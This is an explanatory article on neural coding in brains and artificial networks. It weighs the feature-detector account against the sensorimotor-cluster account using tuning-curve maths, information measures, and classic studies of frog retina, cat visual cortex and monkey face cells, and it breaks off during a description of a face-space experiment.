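# What neurons and network units encode: feature detectors or sensorimotor clusters

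## What does it mean to say that a neuron encodes something?

Neural coding is the study of how the activity of nerve cells, or neurons, relates to what an animal senses and does. A neuron receives signals from other cells and sends brief electrical pulses (spikes) along a fibre called the axon. Researchers usually summarise its output as a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. When they report that a neuron "encodes" the angle of a line or the presence of a face, they mean at least that its firing rate depends on that thing in a regular way, but they disagree about what else the word should mean.

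The same dispute arises over artificial neural networks, which consist of units. A unit takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation, which corresponds to a neuron's firing rate. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given unit will respond to. Researchers have to find out by experiment, much as physiologists do with neurons.

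### Receptive fields, tuning curves and populations

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the sensory input that can change its response. For many neurons in the visual part of the brain, this is a small patch of the scene. Within the patch, an experimenter can vary one property at a time, such as the angle of a bar, and plot the neuron's average firing rate against it to get a tuning curve. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, compare the neuron to a radio that picks up one band of frequencies. Their classic example comes from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who found neurons in the cat's visual cortex whose firing varied with the position and angle of an edge. The tuning curve for angle is bell-shaped, peaking at one "preferred" angle.

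The horizontal axis of a tuning curve can represent a sound or a planned movement as well as something the animal sees. deCharms and Zador (2000), in *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, list tuning to sound frequency in the auditory cortex and to the direction of a planned reach in the motor cortex.

A single neuron's firing rate rarely identifies the stimulus. Suppose a neuron fires most for a horizontal bar, and fires at 30 spikes per second when the bar tilts by 20 degrees in either direction. A rate of 30 spikes per second is then consistent with both tilts. A second neuron that fires most for a bar tilted 30 degrees clockwise would fire fast for the clockwise tilt and hardly at all for the counterclockwise one, so the two neurons together distinguish the tilts. A population code spreads information over many neurons in this way. A later neuron could read such a code by taking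 a weighted sum of the activities, which Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, call a biologically plausible computation for a single cell. They add that information an analyst can extract counts as a representation only if later neurons use it.

Tuning curves are limited too, because they are averages over one or a few variables that an experimenter chose. A neuron's firing also depends on context, the animal's internal state and the rest of the network. Kriegeskorte and Wei warn against treating the curve as the mechanism.

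### One neuron, two readings

Suppose a neuron fires whenever a person walking down a street steps up onto a kerb. Each time, the kerb forms a horizontal edge low in the person's field of view, the person lifts a foot higher than usual, and the sole lands a little early, on raised ground.

A feature detector is a neuron or unit whose activity signals that a particular property of the stimulus is present. On the feature-detector account, the neuron here would signal an edge. It fires because a horizontal contour of a certain size lies in its receptive field, and other parts of the brain identify the contour as part of a kerb and determine what the legs should do.

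On the sensorimotor account, the neuron signals a recurring kind of situation, in which that sight, that lift of the foot and that early landing go together. Each point in sensorimotor space combines what the walker senses, does and senses next. Most of this space is empty because most combinations never happen. Stepping up a kerb happens often, and it fills a region separate from the regions for walking on the flat or climbing a ladder. Such a region is a sensorimotor cluster, and the neuron's firing signals that the walker is in it. "Sensorimotor cluster account" is a label for several related proposals by different authors, with no single founding text.

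Under both readings, the neuron fires when someone is about to climb a kerb. The readings differ when the same edge falls on the retina but there is no step to climb, as can happen with a white line painted across the road or a kerb seen from a bus seat. A pure edge detector fires in both cases, while a neuron tied to the whole situation should fire less or stop.

### Which variables, and what shape?

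This contrast involves two separate questions. The first is whether the firing depends on the stimulus alone or on the stimulus together with the action and its result. The second is what shape that dependence takes. The response may keep rising along some direction (ramp tuning), or it may peak at one point and fall off on every side (bump tuning).

A simple formula for a ramp is

r = max(0, w·x − b).

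Here r is the response, x is the list of input values, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a threshold. The product w·x means "multiply each input by its weight and add up", and the max replaces negative results with zero. Many artificial units compute exactly this. A simple formula for a bump is

r = exp(−|x − c|²/2σ²),

where c is the point at which the response peaks, |x − c| is the distance from that point, and σ sets the width.

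To see the difference, let x hold two numbers, the height of the kerb in view and how high the foot lifts, each scaled so that 1 is ordinary. The ramp has weights w = (1, 1) and threshold b = 1. An ordinary kerb met with an ordinary step is x = (1, 1), so w·x = 2 and the ramp's response is r = 2 − 1 = 1. The bump is centred on that point, c = (1, 1), with σ = 0.5, so 2σ² = 0.5. Its response there is also r = 1, because the distance from the centre is zero. If the kerb and the lift are both twice as high, x = (2, 2), the squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2 and the bump's response is r = exp(−2/0.5) = exp(−4), about 0.02.

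| Kerb height, foot lift | Ramp | Bump |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.14 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0) | 1 | 0.02 |
| (2, 2) | 3 | 0.02 |

With the ramp, but not the bump, more of one variable can make up for less of another, so a high kerb with no step gives the same response as an ordinary kerb with an ordinary step. The two are nearly indistinguishable if the experimenter tests only presence and absence, the values 0 and 1. Their responses diverge at (2, 0) and (2, 2), so an experiment meant to tell a cluster from a direction has to test values beyond the typical ones.

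Whether a response looks like a ramp or a bump also depends on which property of the stimulus one varies. A unit that adds up the light along a horizontal strip gives a ramp when the contrast of a bar increases and a peaked curve when the bar rotates, because a tilted bar puts less of its light on the strip. Expanding the square gives |x − c|² = |x|² + |c|² − 2c·x. If c and every input have length 1, this equals 2 − 2c·x, and the bump formula becomes exp(−(1 − c·x)/σ²), which rises with c·x. For inputs of fixed length, a bump centred on c and a ramp with weights c therefore put the stimuli in the same order wherever the ramp is above its threshold. This makes the textbook bell-shaped curve for angle weak evidence about the shape of the response in the full space of inputs.

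Peaked and ramp-shaped tuning curves are both common in real neurons. To study why, Salinas (2006), in *How Behavioral Constraints May Determine Optimal Sensory Representations*, built a model in which a few noisy sensory neurons drive a larger number of motor neurons through weighted sums. He then searched for the sensory tuning curves that brought the motor neurons closest to a required set of responses. The best curves were ramps when the required responses rose or fell steadily with the stimulus, and had peaks when the required responses went up and down. Changing only how often each stimulus occurred never produced ramps. Salinas suggests that contrast and loudness favour ramps because a stronger stimulus more often calls for action, while the angle of a bar has no such bias. The model is linear and he chose the families of motor responses by hand, so it shows what could shape tuning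 curves rather than what did. It still suggests that a neuron's role is hard to infer from its tuning curve, because the model's sensory neurons respond only to the stimulus but the shape of their response depends on what the animal has to do.

The shape of a tuning curve also affects how much a strong response reveals about the stimulus. *The influence of population size, noise strength and behavioral task*, which compares peaked and rising curves, notes that a strong response from a peaked neuron points to a narrow range of stimuli, whereas any stimulus on the upper plateau of a rising curve can produce one. Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that, with constant Gaussian noise, a neuron's local precision about a stimulus value (its Fisher information) equals the squared slope of its tuning curve. The slope of a Gaussian tuning curve is zero at the peak and steepest one standard deviation away,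 so the neuron best distinguishes between similar stimuli that differ from the one that excites it most.

Crossing the two questions gives four kinds of neuron:

| | Ramp | Bump |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus alone | Fires faster the stronger the contrast of the edge | Fires most for a horizontal edge, less as it tilts either way |
| Stimulus, action and result | Fires faster as kerb, lift and early landing increase, and a surplus of one can make up for a lack of another | Fires most for an ordinary kerb, step and landing together, less when any of them departs from the usual |

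Feature detectors belong in the top row, in either column. The sensorimotor cluster account, in its pure form, covers only the bottom right cell. Much of the evidence therefore bears on only one of the two questions. If walking changes how a visual neuron fires, the neuron belongs in the bottom row, but its response may still be a ramp. If a neuron's firing peaks at one combination of visual properties, the neuron marks a cluster of sights, but its firing may not depend on action.

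### Four kinds of evidence

People mean more by encoding than that a neuron's firing depends in some way on a variable. DeCharms and Zador imagine two neurons that respond identically to moving images, one of which has no axon. Its firing carries as much information about motion as the other's, but nothing in the brain receives it, so the neuron represents motion only for an experimenter recording from it. They conclude that a representation needs both content and function.

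*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, 2026) divides the evidence more finely, distinguishing sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. It offers these as a way to sort findings and leaves aside the philosophical question of what a representation is.

The formulas for the first three use two quantities, entropy and mutual information. The entropy H(s) = −Σ p(sᵢ) log p(sᵢ) measures how uncertain the value of a variable s is, where p(sᵢ) is the probability of each value. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, so a fair coin flip has 1 bit and four equally likely outcomes have 2. The mutual information I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r) is how much knowing r reduces the uncertainty about s.

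A hypothetical kerb neuron is silent when no edge is in view and no foot is lifted. It fires at 10 spikes per second for a lift alone, 20 for an edge alone and 30 for both. We assume that the four cases are equally likely and that there is no noise. The feature of interest, s, is the edge, the other feature, n, is the lift, and r is the firing rate.

**Sensitivity** is the fraction of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes, I(s;r)/H(s). Any rate of 20 or more means an edge, so the response removes the whole bit of uncertainty and the neuron's sensitivity is 1/1 = 1.

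**Specificity** is the share of the response's variation that the feature explains, I(s;r)/H(r). The four firing rates have an entropy of 2 bits and the edge accounts for 1 bit, so the specificity is 1/2.

**Invariance** means that the response does not depend on the other feature once the feature of interest is fixed. Its formula is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s), where |s means "given s". With the edge fixed, 1 bit of variation remains and the lift accounts for all of it, so the score is 1 − 1/1 = 0. If the extra 10 spikes had come from random noise, specificity would still be 1/2, but invariance to the lift would be 1.

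As an edge detector, this neuron has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, and it is not at all invariant to what the foot does. But s can have several dimensions. If s includes both the edge and the lift, H(s), H(r) and I(s;r) all equal 2 bits, so the same neuron has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1.

That list depends on the experiment. Pohl and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to colour but seems to respond to the ripeness of apples, because the experimenter used a variety that is red when ripe. The kerb neuron would be misread in a similar way if the walker sat still. The lift would never vary, the only firing rates would be 0 and 20, and specificity to the edge would rise to 1. The recording would not show that the neuron's firing also depends on action. An experiment on an animal that cannot move will tend to find feature detectors, whether or not that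 is the best description of the neurons.

If a neuron instead fires only when edge and lift occur together, its sensitivity to the edge is about 0.31, rising to 0.5 when the lift is held fixed. In a supplement to the 2024 preprint of their paper, Pohl and colleagues treat such a rise as a sign that the neuron responds to a combination. Their extreme case is a neuron that fires when exactly one of two things is present. Its sensitivity is 0 to each alone and 1 to the combination.

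None of these scores shows the shape of a neuron's response, because they depend on which responses go with which situations and not on the order of the firing rates. If the kerb neuron fired at 30 for a lift alone and at 10 for both, its response would no longer be a ramp, but every score above would stay the same.

**Functionality** means that the brain uses the information. This is a causal claim, and Pohl and colleagues accordingly give it no formula of the same kind. The nearest thing is the intersection information of Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, which measures the part of a response's information about the stimulus that also informs the animal's choice. With S for the stimulus, R for the response and C for the choice, they define it as

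I_II(S;R;C) = min{SI(C:{S;R}), SI(S:{R;C})},

where SI(C:{S;R}) is the information about C that S and R share, so that either could supply it. The measure is most useful for ruling neurons out. Suppose that later circuits use the kerb neuron only to time the swing of the arms, which follows the lift and has nothing to do with the edge. The neuron then carries information about the edge and about the arm swing, but the two have nothing in common, and the intersection information is zero.

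A high value is less conclusive. Suppose the walker shortens stride at every kerb and never otherwise. The edge, the stride and the neuron's response then match every time, so the intersection information is 1 bit, the maximum. It would be 1 bit even if the neuron had no axon, since information about the edge could reach the legs by another route. Independent noise in the neuron can help to expose this, because the neuron's errors affect the stride only if the neuron drives it. But passive recording cannot rule out an unobserved common cause, so Pohl and colleagues put most weight on interventions, in which researchers silence or stimulate the neurons and observe what changes. Their standard example is a 1990 experiment in which Salzman, Britten and Newsome stimulated neurons with a known preferred direction of motion in a monkey's brain, and the animal's reports of what it saw shifted towards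 that direction.

Few studies supply all four kinds of evidence on their own, but some lines of research have accumulated them. Pohl and colleagues cite place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. An observer can work out the animal's position from the population's activity, and the cells keep firing in the same place when any one visual cue is removed. When experimenters stimulated cells tied to a place where an animal had earlier found a reward, the animal behaved as if it were there. This is good evidence that the brain uses the signal, but the signal could equally well be of location alone, which other circuits turn into action, or of a place together with what the animal does there.

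## Do neurons in early vision detect edges?

Early vision covers the retina and the first parts of the brain that receive its signals. Physiologists developed the idea of a feature detector by studying these areas, first in frogs and then in cats, and the edge detector is still the standard example. Most of the animals in these experiments could not move, so the results provide little evidence about the role of action.

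### The frog's retina

Ganglion cells are the output neurons of the retina, and their axons form the optic nerve. In the 1930s Keffer Hartline mapped their receptive fields in the frog with small spots of light and found three types of cell. ON cells fire when a spot appears, OFF cells fire when it disappears, and ON-OFF cells fire briefly at both. *Summation and inhibition in the frog's retina* (Barlow, 1953) found that light in the outer part of an ON-OFF cell's field weakens the response to light at the centre. Such a cell responds more to uneven illumination than to the amount of light, and it is very sensitive to movement. Its field is about as wide as a fly appears from the frog's striking distance, and Barlow suggested that these cells act as fly detectors.

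Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, suspected that testing cells with spots of light was misleading, because a spot has a size, an outline and a contrast as well as a brightness, and a cell might respond to any of them. They laid a frog on a cork platform under a moist cloth, which makes the animal keep still, and put a grey aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. They used a magnet on the outside of the hemisphere to move small objects around on the inside. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve and from the fibres' endings in the tectum, the main visual area of the frog's brain. Almost all the fibres fell into four types. Their receptive fields are given here in degrees of visual angle (a finger held at arm's length is about two degrees wide).

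| Type of fibre | Width of field | What makes it fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | About 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that enters the field, even if it then stops |
| Net convexity | Larger, for example 7° | A small dark object with a curved or pointed outline |
| Moving edge | About 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Net dimming | About 15° | A drop in brightness, most of all at the centre of the field |

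When the experimenters moved an 8° dark square through a convexity fibre's 7° field, the fibre did not respond if a straight side went first, but it responded well if a corner did. It also kept firing after a small object had entered the field and stopped, until the experimenters switched off the light for a tenth of a second. The fibre did not respond when they waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but stopped responding when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

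Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers" because they fire most when a small dark object enters their receptive field, stops and then moves about in jerks. Lighting and background movement have little effect on the response. A frog will starve among motionless food but leaps at anything insect-sized that moves like an insect, so the name fits the animal's needs.

But this interpretation goes further than the recordings. Barlow's fly detectors were ON-OFF cells, which Lettvin and colleagues identified with their own moving-edge fibres. The two papers had therefore given much the same job to different cells, each because the cell's responses suited it. Neither study traced the signal to a strike at a fly. In Pohl and colleagues' terms, the frog experiments provide good evidence of sensitivity and of invariance to lighting, but little evidence of functionality.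 Lettvin and colleagues also recorded from cells deeper in the tectum, and none of those responded like any of the four fibre types. The smallest receptive fields of these deeper cells were over 30° wide, which suggests that the next stage combines signals from many fibres.

Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality that excites it most, and held that the fibre measures how much of that quality a stimulus has. This implies that firing should rise steadily with the quality. Convexity fibres do fire faster as an object's outline becomes more sharply curved, but only until the object shrinks to about half the width of the receptive field. Below about 1°, the response to an object moving across the field declines, so the same fibre responds most to an intermediate size. Lettvin and colleagues decided against measuring such curves systematically because a moving pattern has too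 many independent properties to vary them all. They also found axons running from the tectum back to the retina and thought that these altered the sensitivity of ganglion cells. If so, the eye's output depends on signals from the brain as well as on the stimulus.

### Lines and edges in the cat's cortex

In cats, signals from the retina reach the primary visual cortex, or V1, through a relay called the lateral geniculate body. Geniculate cells have round receptive fields. In an on-centre cell, light in the middle of the field excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring suppresses it. In an off-centre cell, these effects are reversed.

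Hubel and Wiesel first tried the same spots on cells in V1, but the cells did not respond. In 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into their instrument, and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel put it in a quotation from *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research. The cell was responding to the faint line cast by the edge of the slide. In *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel reported cells that responded to bars of light at particular angles.

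In the larger study, *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel anaesthetised 40 cats, paralysed them to keep their eyes still, and projected patterns of light onto a screen 1.5 metres away while a fine tungsten electrode recorded the spikes of single cells. They described 303 cells and classed 233 of them as **simple**. A simple cell's receptive field consists of excitatory and inhibitory regions with straight, parallel borders. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between opposing regions, and a map made with small spots roughly predicts how the cell will respond to other shapes. Turning a well-placed bar by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it.

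The other 70 cells were **complex**. They too responded only to lines or borders at a certain angle, but the stimulus could be anywhere within a fairly large field. Spots produced weak, mixed or no responses, so Hubel and Wiesel had to find the best stimulus for each cell by trial and error. One cell responded only weakly to everything they projected, but fired vigorously when they stuck a horizontal strip of black tape on the bright screen.

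The usual name for these neurons, edge detectors, fits only about one in six of the cells that Hubel and Wiesel counted. They used "edge" for a single border between a light and a dark area, and "slit" for a narrow bar of light. Of the 116 simple cells whose fields they mapped in detail, only 17 had the two-region field that responds best to an edge. Most of the others had a narrow central strip with a flank on either side, and those respond best to a light or dark line. Among the complex cells, 14 responded to edges, 50 to slits and 6 to dark bars. In total, 31 of the 186 cells were edge cells. Nearly all the cells' responses depended on the orientation of the stimulus.

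Anaesthesia and paralysis might have removed any influence of movement. But Hubel and Wiesel compared their results with Hubel's earlier recordings from awake, unrestrained cats and found the same basic layout of receptive fields. The cells differed mainly in how vigorously they responded and how they fired without a stimulus. This supports a visual description of the fields, but leaves open whether the differences in vigour depend on what the animal is doing.

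### How round fields could make a line detector

No cell in the geniculate body has an orientation preference, so this preference must arise in the cortex. Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each simple cell receives input from a group of geniculate cells whose receptive field centres lie along a straight line.

1. Four on-centre geniculate cells have their centres in a vertical row. Each adds 10 to the input of one cortical cell when light covers its centre.
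2. A vertical slit as wide as a centre covers all four, and the cortical cell receives 40.
3. A horizontal slit covers one centre, and the cortical cell receives 10. Part of the slit may also fall on the surrounds of neighbouring cells and reduce their output.
4. Light over the whole area covers the centres and the surrounds together. The two largely cancel in every geniculate cell, and the cortical cell receives little.
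5. If the cortical cell fires only when its input exceeds 20, it responds to the vertical slit and to nothing else on this list.

Their diagram shows only the converging inputs, so the threshold in the last step is an addition. A longer row would make the cell more selective for orientation, because a slight tilt would move the slit off the centres at both ends. An off-centre row beside an on-centre row would make the cell respond to an edge.

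Complex cells could arise by a second round of the same process. If several simple cells prefer the same orientation at slightly different positions, and all excite another cell, that cell will respond to a line at that orientation in any of those positions. Hubel and Wiesel noted that this cell is in one sense less selective than the cells that feed it, since it generalises over position. They had no direct evidence for either scheme and warned against taking the diagrams literally. Recording from a cortical cell and all its inputs was far beyond the techniques of the time.

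Hubel and Wiesel also compared their cells with the frog's. The responses of complex cells, like those of the frog's fibres, cannot be predicted from their responses to spots of light. Cells with this property appear at the third neuron in the frog's visual pathway, but only at the sixth in the cat's. Hubel and Wiesel explained the difference by proposing that a frog's vision is specialised for a few stereotyped patterns or situations, whereas a cat needs sharper, more versatile vision. An orientation-selective cell is useful for recognising many different objects, so it is harder to link to any single behaviour than a bug perceiver is.

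### Gabor filters and the energy model

Later researchers turned these descriptions into formulas. The usual model of a simple cell's field is a Gabor filter, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor. It is a set of stripes that fades out with distance from the centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²)/2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ),

where u = x cos θ + y sin θ is the distance across the stripes and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ is the distance along them. The angle θ sets the orientation, λ the spacing of the stripes, σ the size of the patch and γ how elongated it is. The phase φ slides the stripes sideways under the patch. With φ = 0 the filter has a bright central strip and dark flanks. With φ = −90° it has one dark and one bright region side by side, which is the field of Hubel and Wiesel's edge cells. The response is then a ramp, r = max(0, w·x − b), with g as the weights, the brightness of the image at each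 point as the inputs and a threshold of zero.

The energy model of complex cells comes from work on motion perception by Edward Adelson and James Bergen in 1985. It passes the image through two Gabor filters that differ only in phase, by a quarter of a cycle, and adds the squares of the results:

E = (g₁·I)² + (g₂·I)²,

where I is the image. As a line moves across the field, one filter's output tends to fall as the other's grows, so the sum changes less than either output does.

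To compute a case by hand, let the stripes be vertical and divide the field into five vertical columns at u = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 4 and σ = 1.7, the weights of the two filters come to

g₁ = (−0.5, 0, 1, 0, −0.5) and g₂ = (0, −0.84, 0, 0.84, 0).

A vertical line of light in the column at u = 1 is I = (0, 0, 0, 1, 0). The first filter gives 0 and the second gives 0.84, so E = 0² + 0.84² = 0.71. For an edge with its bright side on the right, I = (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The first filter gives −0.5, the second gives 0.84, and E = 0.25 + 0.71 = 0.96.

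| Stimulus | Simple cell with g₁ | Simple cell with g₂ | Energy model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line at the centre | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Line one column to the right | 0 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Edge, bright on the right | 0 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Even light, or a horizontal line across all columns | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column fits poorly with the label "edge detector". The cell with g₂ has the classic edge-type field, yet it responds equally to an edge and to a thin line in the right place. The energy model barely distinguishes lines from edges. Its response also rises with contrast, so a weaker line at the centre could produce the same response as a stronger one off to the side. If a neuron works like this, identifying what is in view requires the responses of other neurons too.

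Real complex cells vary more than the energy model predicts. One of Hubel and Wiesel's cells responded to vertical edges across a field 16° long, but poorly or not at all to slits. It fired when light to the left of the edge came on, but when the light was to the right, it fired only as the light went off. Reversing an edge does not change E, so the energy model cannot produce this behaviour.

### Barlow's doctrine and sparse coding

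Barlow did not accept the frog results straight away. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalled hearing of them from Hartline and thought that neither of them believed much of it at first. He later gave the feature-detector account its best-known general statement. In 1972 Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, put forward five "dogmas" about how the firing of single neurons relates to perception:

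1. The interactions between cells are the right level at which to explain what a nervous system does.
2. A sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible.
3. Development and experience match each neuron's "trigger feature" to patterns that recur in the input.
4. Perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each standing for something about as complex as the meaning of a word.
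5. A high firing rate means a high certainty that the trigger feature is present.

Under the fifth dogma, the firing rate measures certainty that a feature is present, whereas under the rule that Lettvin and colleagues used, it measures how much of a quality there is. Under both, a faint edge should produce a low rate, because it has little contrast and is hard to be sure of. But the g₂ cell fires equally for the edge and the thin line in the example above, so its rate cannot be the certainty that there is an edge unless something else has already excluded a line.

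The second dogma leads to a different explanation of edge-like filters. Bruno Olshausen and David Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images*, asked which set of patterns would let a network describe photographs of natural scenes with few active units. Each small patch I of an image is rebuilt from patterns φᵢ in amounts aᵢ, and the network minimises

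E = Σₓ [I(x) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ).

Here E and λ are unrelated to those in the energy model, and φᵢ is a pattern. The first term is the error between the patch and its reconstruction. In the second term, S grows with the size of aᵢ, for instance S(a) = |a|, so every active unit adds a penalty, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Learning alternates between two steps. With the patterns fixed, the network finds the amounts aᵢ that minimise E for a patch. It then changes each pattern slightly, in proportion to aᵢ times the remaining error, and moves on to other patches. Patterns that started out random became localised, oriented filters much like those of simple cells.

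The edges come from the photographs, not the objective, as a patch of four pixels in a column can show. One possible set of patterns has a single bright pixel in each. Another has four patterns that cover the whole column: (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½) and (½, −½, ½, −½). Either set can rebuild any patch exactly, so only the total activity matters. A bright line, (1, 1, 1, 1), needs all four single-pixel patterns in amounts of 1, for a total of 4, while the second set needs only its first pattern in the amount 2, for a total of 2. An isolated spot, (1, 0, 0, 0), needs one single-pixel pattern in the amount 1, while the second set needs all four patterns in amounts of ½, for a total of 2. If a share p of the patches are lines and the rest are spots, the average total is 1 + 3p for the single pixels and 2 for the second set. The second set therefore needs less activity on average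 when more than a third of the patches are lines.

Natural images contain many contours, and neighbouring points along a contour change together, which favours elongated patterns. Contours also bend and end, so patterns that run across a whole image would seldom fit. The sparseness term is essential for keeping the patterns local. Principal component analysis, a standard method that has no such term and uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, gives patterns that spread over the entire patch.

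Sparse coding makes it harder to infer a neuron's function from its filter. An edge-shaped filter may exist because it is an efficient building block for describing scenes, even if no later neuron uses information about edges. Units in the model also compete, so a unit whose pattern matches a contour fairly well may stay near zero if another unit accounts for the contour better. Its activity therefore depends on the other units as well as on the stimulus. Similar filters appear in the first layers of artificial networks that learn to label photographs, which suggests that quite different objectives can produce them. These findings suggest why minimising E would be useful to the cortex, but they do not prove that the cortex does so.

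### How well does the label hold up?

A description of a neuron should predict its response to stimuli other than those used to develop the description. For V1, the natural test is ordinary scenes. In *What Is the Other 85 Percent of V1 Doing?* (2006), Olshausen and Field estimated that the standard account covered only about 15 percent of what V1 does. Their estimate reflected how poorly models predicted responses to natural scenes, and also allowed for the many neurons that electrodes tend to miss because they rarely fire. The figure is rough and partly a matter of judgement, but the chapter made clear that a model can predict responses to bars and gratings well and still fail with photographs.

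The choice of stimuli adds to the problem. Kreiman (2019), in *What do neurons really want?*, notes that a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, allows 2 to the power of 10,000 images, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Experimenters can show a neuron only a tiny sample of these, and they often start with whatever worked before. Since Hubel and Wiesel's discovery, they have tried oriented bars and gratings in practically every species and every visual area. Many neurons respond to them, but Kreiman argues that we still don't know whether these stimuli are the best ones for any of those cells. He also thinks that verbal labels are too vague to test, and would replace them with models that predict the neurons' responses to images.

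In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Edgar Walker and colleagues recorded how thousands of neurons in mouse V1 responded to natural images and trained an artificial network to predict those responses. They then adjusted an image step by step to maximize the network's predicted response for one neuron, and showed the mouse the finished image while recording from that same neuron. These images excited the neurons more than the control images did. Many contained corners, curves or checkerboard patterns and looked quite unlike Gabor filters.

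This is strong evidence against "edge detector" as a general name for neurons in mouse V1. It is weaker evidence about cats and monkeys, because mice have much blurrier vision and their visual system is organised differently. An optimised image also shows only where a response is highest, not whether the response is a ramp or a bump. Even so, the study improves on Hubel and Wiesel's trial and error because the search was not restricted to shapes the experimenters had thought of.

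More recent models predict responses to a wider range of stimuli. Eric Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained a network on the responses of neurons in the visual cortex of several mice to natural videos. With a small amount of further data, the network could predict the responses of neurons in new mice. It also predicted responses to noise patterns and moving dots, which were not part of its training. A short label such as "edge detector" was supposed to provide this kind of generalisation, but the network achieves it with a very large number of learned weights, so its predictions do not come with a simple statement of what each neuron signals. The network also receives measurements of the mouse's eyes and running speed, because running changes how strongly many of these neurons respond to the same picture.

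## Do face cells detect faces?

Visual signals pass from V1 through several other areas to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), on the lower side of the temporal lobe. Some neurons there, called face cells, respond strongly to faces and weakly to almost everything else. They are the obvious candidates for neurons that detect a whole object rather than a line or an edge.

### From a chance observation to face patches

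Charles Gross and his colleagues began recording from IT in macaque monkeys in the late 1960s. In 1972 they described a cell that responded best to the outline of a monkey's hand. The discovery of face cells was also partly luck. According to Kreiman, Gross and Robert Desimone noticed that IT neurons fired vigorously when one of the investigators passed in front of the monkey. Other groups also found face cells, but these seemed scattered and made up at most 20 to 30 percent of the cells in any one region.

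Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood flow, later showed small areas of IT that respond more to faces than to other objects. These are the face patches. Each point in a scan covers hundreds of thousands of cells, so the scans could not show whether a patch consisted of face cells or just had more of them than its surroundings. Tsao, Freiwald and colleagues (2006), in *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, used scans of two macaques to guide an electrode into the largest patch. They showed the monkeys 16 faces and 80 other images (bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns) and scored each cell with an index,

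FSI = (R_faces − R_other) / (R_faces + R_other),

where R is the mean response to each group. A cell that responds twice as strongly to faces as to the other images scores 1/3, the usual cutoff for a face cell. By this standard, 97 percent of the visually responsive cells were face-selective. That figure includes cells that faces suppressed, and it falls to 90 percent if only excitation counts.

A clock and an apple also produced clear responses across the population in one monkey, and the only effective objects in the other monkey were round too. Tsao and colleagues took this as a sign that the cells analyse visual shape.

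The share of face cells also depends on how one measures it. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested the same part of IT with 1,392 objects and 1,525 faces. About 55 percent of the responsive cells reached their cutoff of 0.2 for d′, the difference between the mean responses to faces and objects divided by the spread of the responses. A face-selective region also need not consist only of face cells. *Single neuron responses underlying face recognition in the human midfusiform face-selective cortex* (2023) describes 78 units in five patients with epilepsy. (A unit is the spikes of one cell, or of a few that the electrode could not separate.) All the recording sites lay in regions that were face-selective in scans, yet every patient had units that responded to places as well as units that responded to faces.

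### A space of faces

Tsao and colleagues could also distinguish individual faces using the activity of 94 cells, with 74 percent accuracy. Cells could carry this information in two obvious ways. Each cell could have bump tuning around one stored face, or exemplar, or it could have ramp tuning to a quality that all faces have to varying degrees.

Earlier findings were mixed. Freiwald, Tsao and Livingstone (2009), in *A face feature space in the macaque temporal lobe*, found that cells in the middle face patch responded to the geometry of facial features, such as the distance between the eyes in a cartoon face, and that most of their tuning curves were ramp-shaped. But in 2010 Freiwald and Tsao reported what looked like exemplar cells in AM, a patch further forward. These cells fired for only a few individuals, whichever way the head was turned.

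Chang and Tsao (2017), in *The code for facial identity in the primate brain*, set out to decide between these accounts by describing every face with 50 numbers:

1. They marked 58 landmarks on each of 200 photographs of faces. The positions of the landmarks describe a face's shape.
2. They warped each photograph until its landmarks reached their average positions. What still differed between the photographs, such as complexion, is a face's appearance.
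3. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which shape and appearance vary most, and kept 25 of each.

Every point in the resulting 50-dimensional space corresponds to a realistic face, with the average face at the origin. Chang and Tsao drew 2,000 faces at random from this space and showed two monkeys each face three to five times, for 150 milliseconds each time. They recorded from 205 cells, 106 in the middle patches and 99 in AM.

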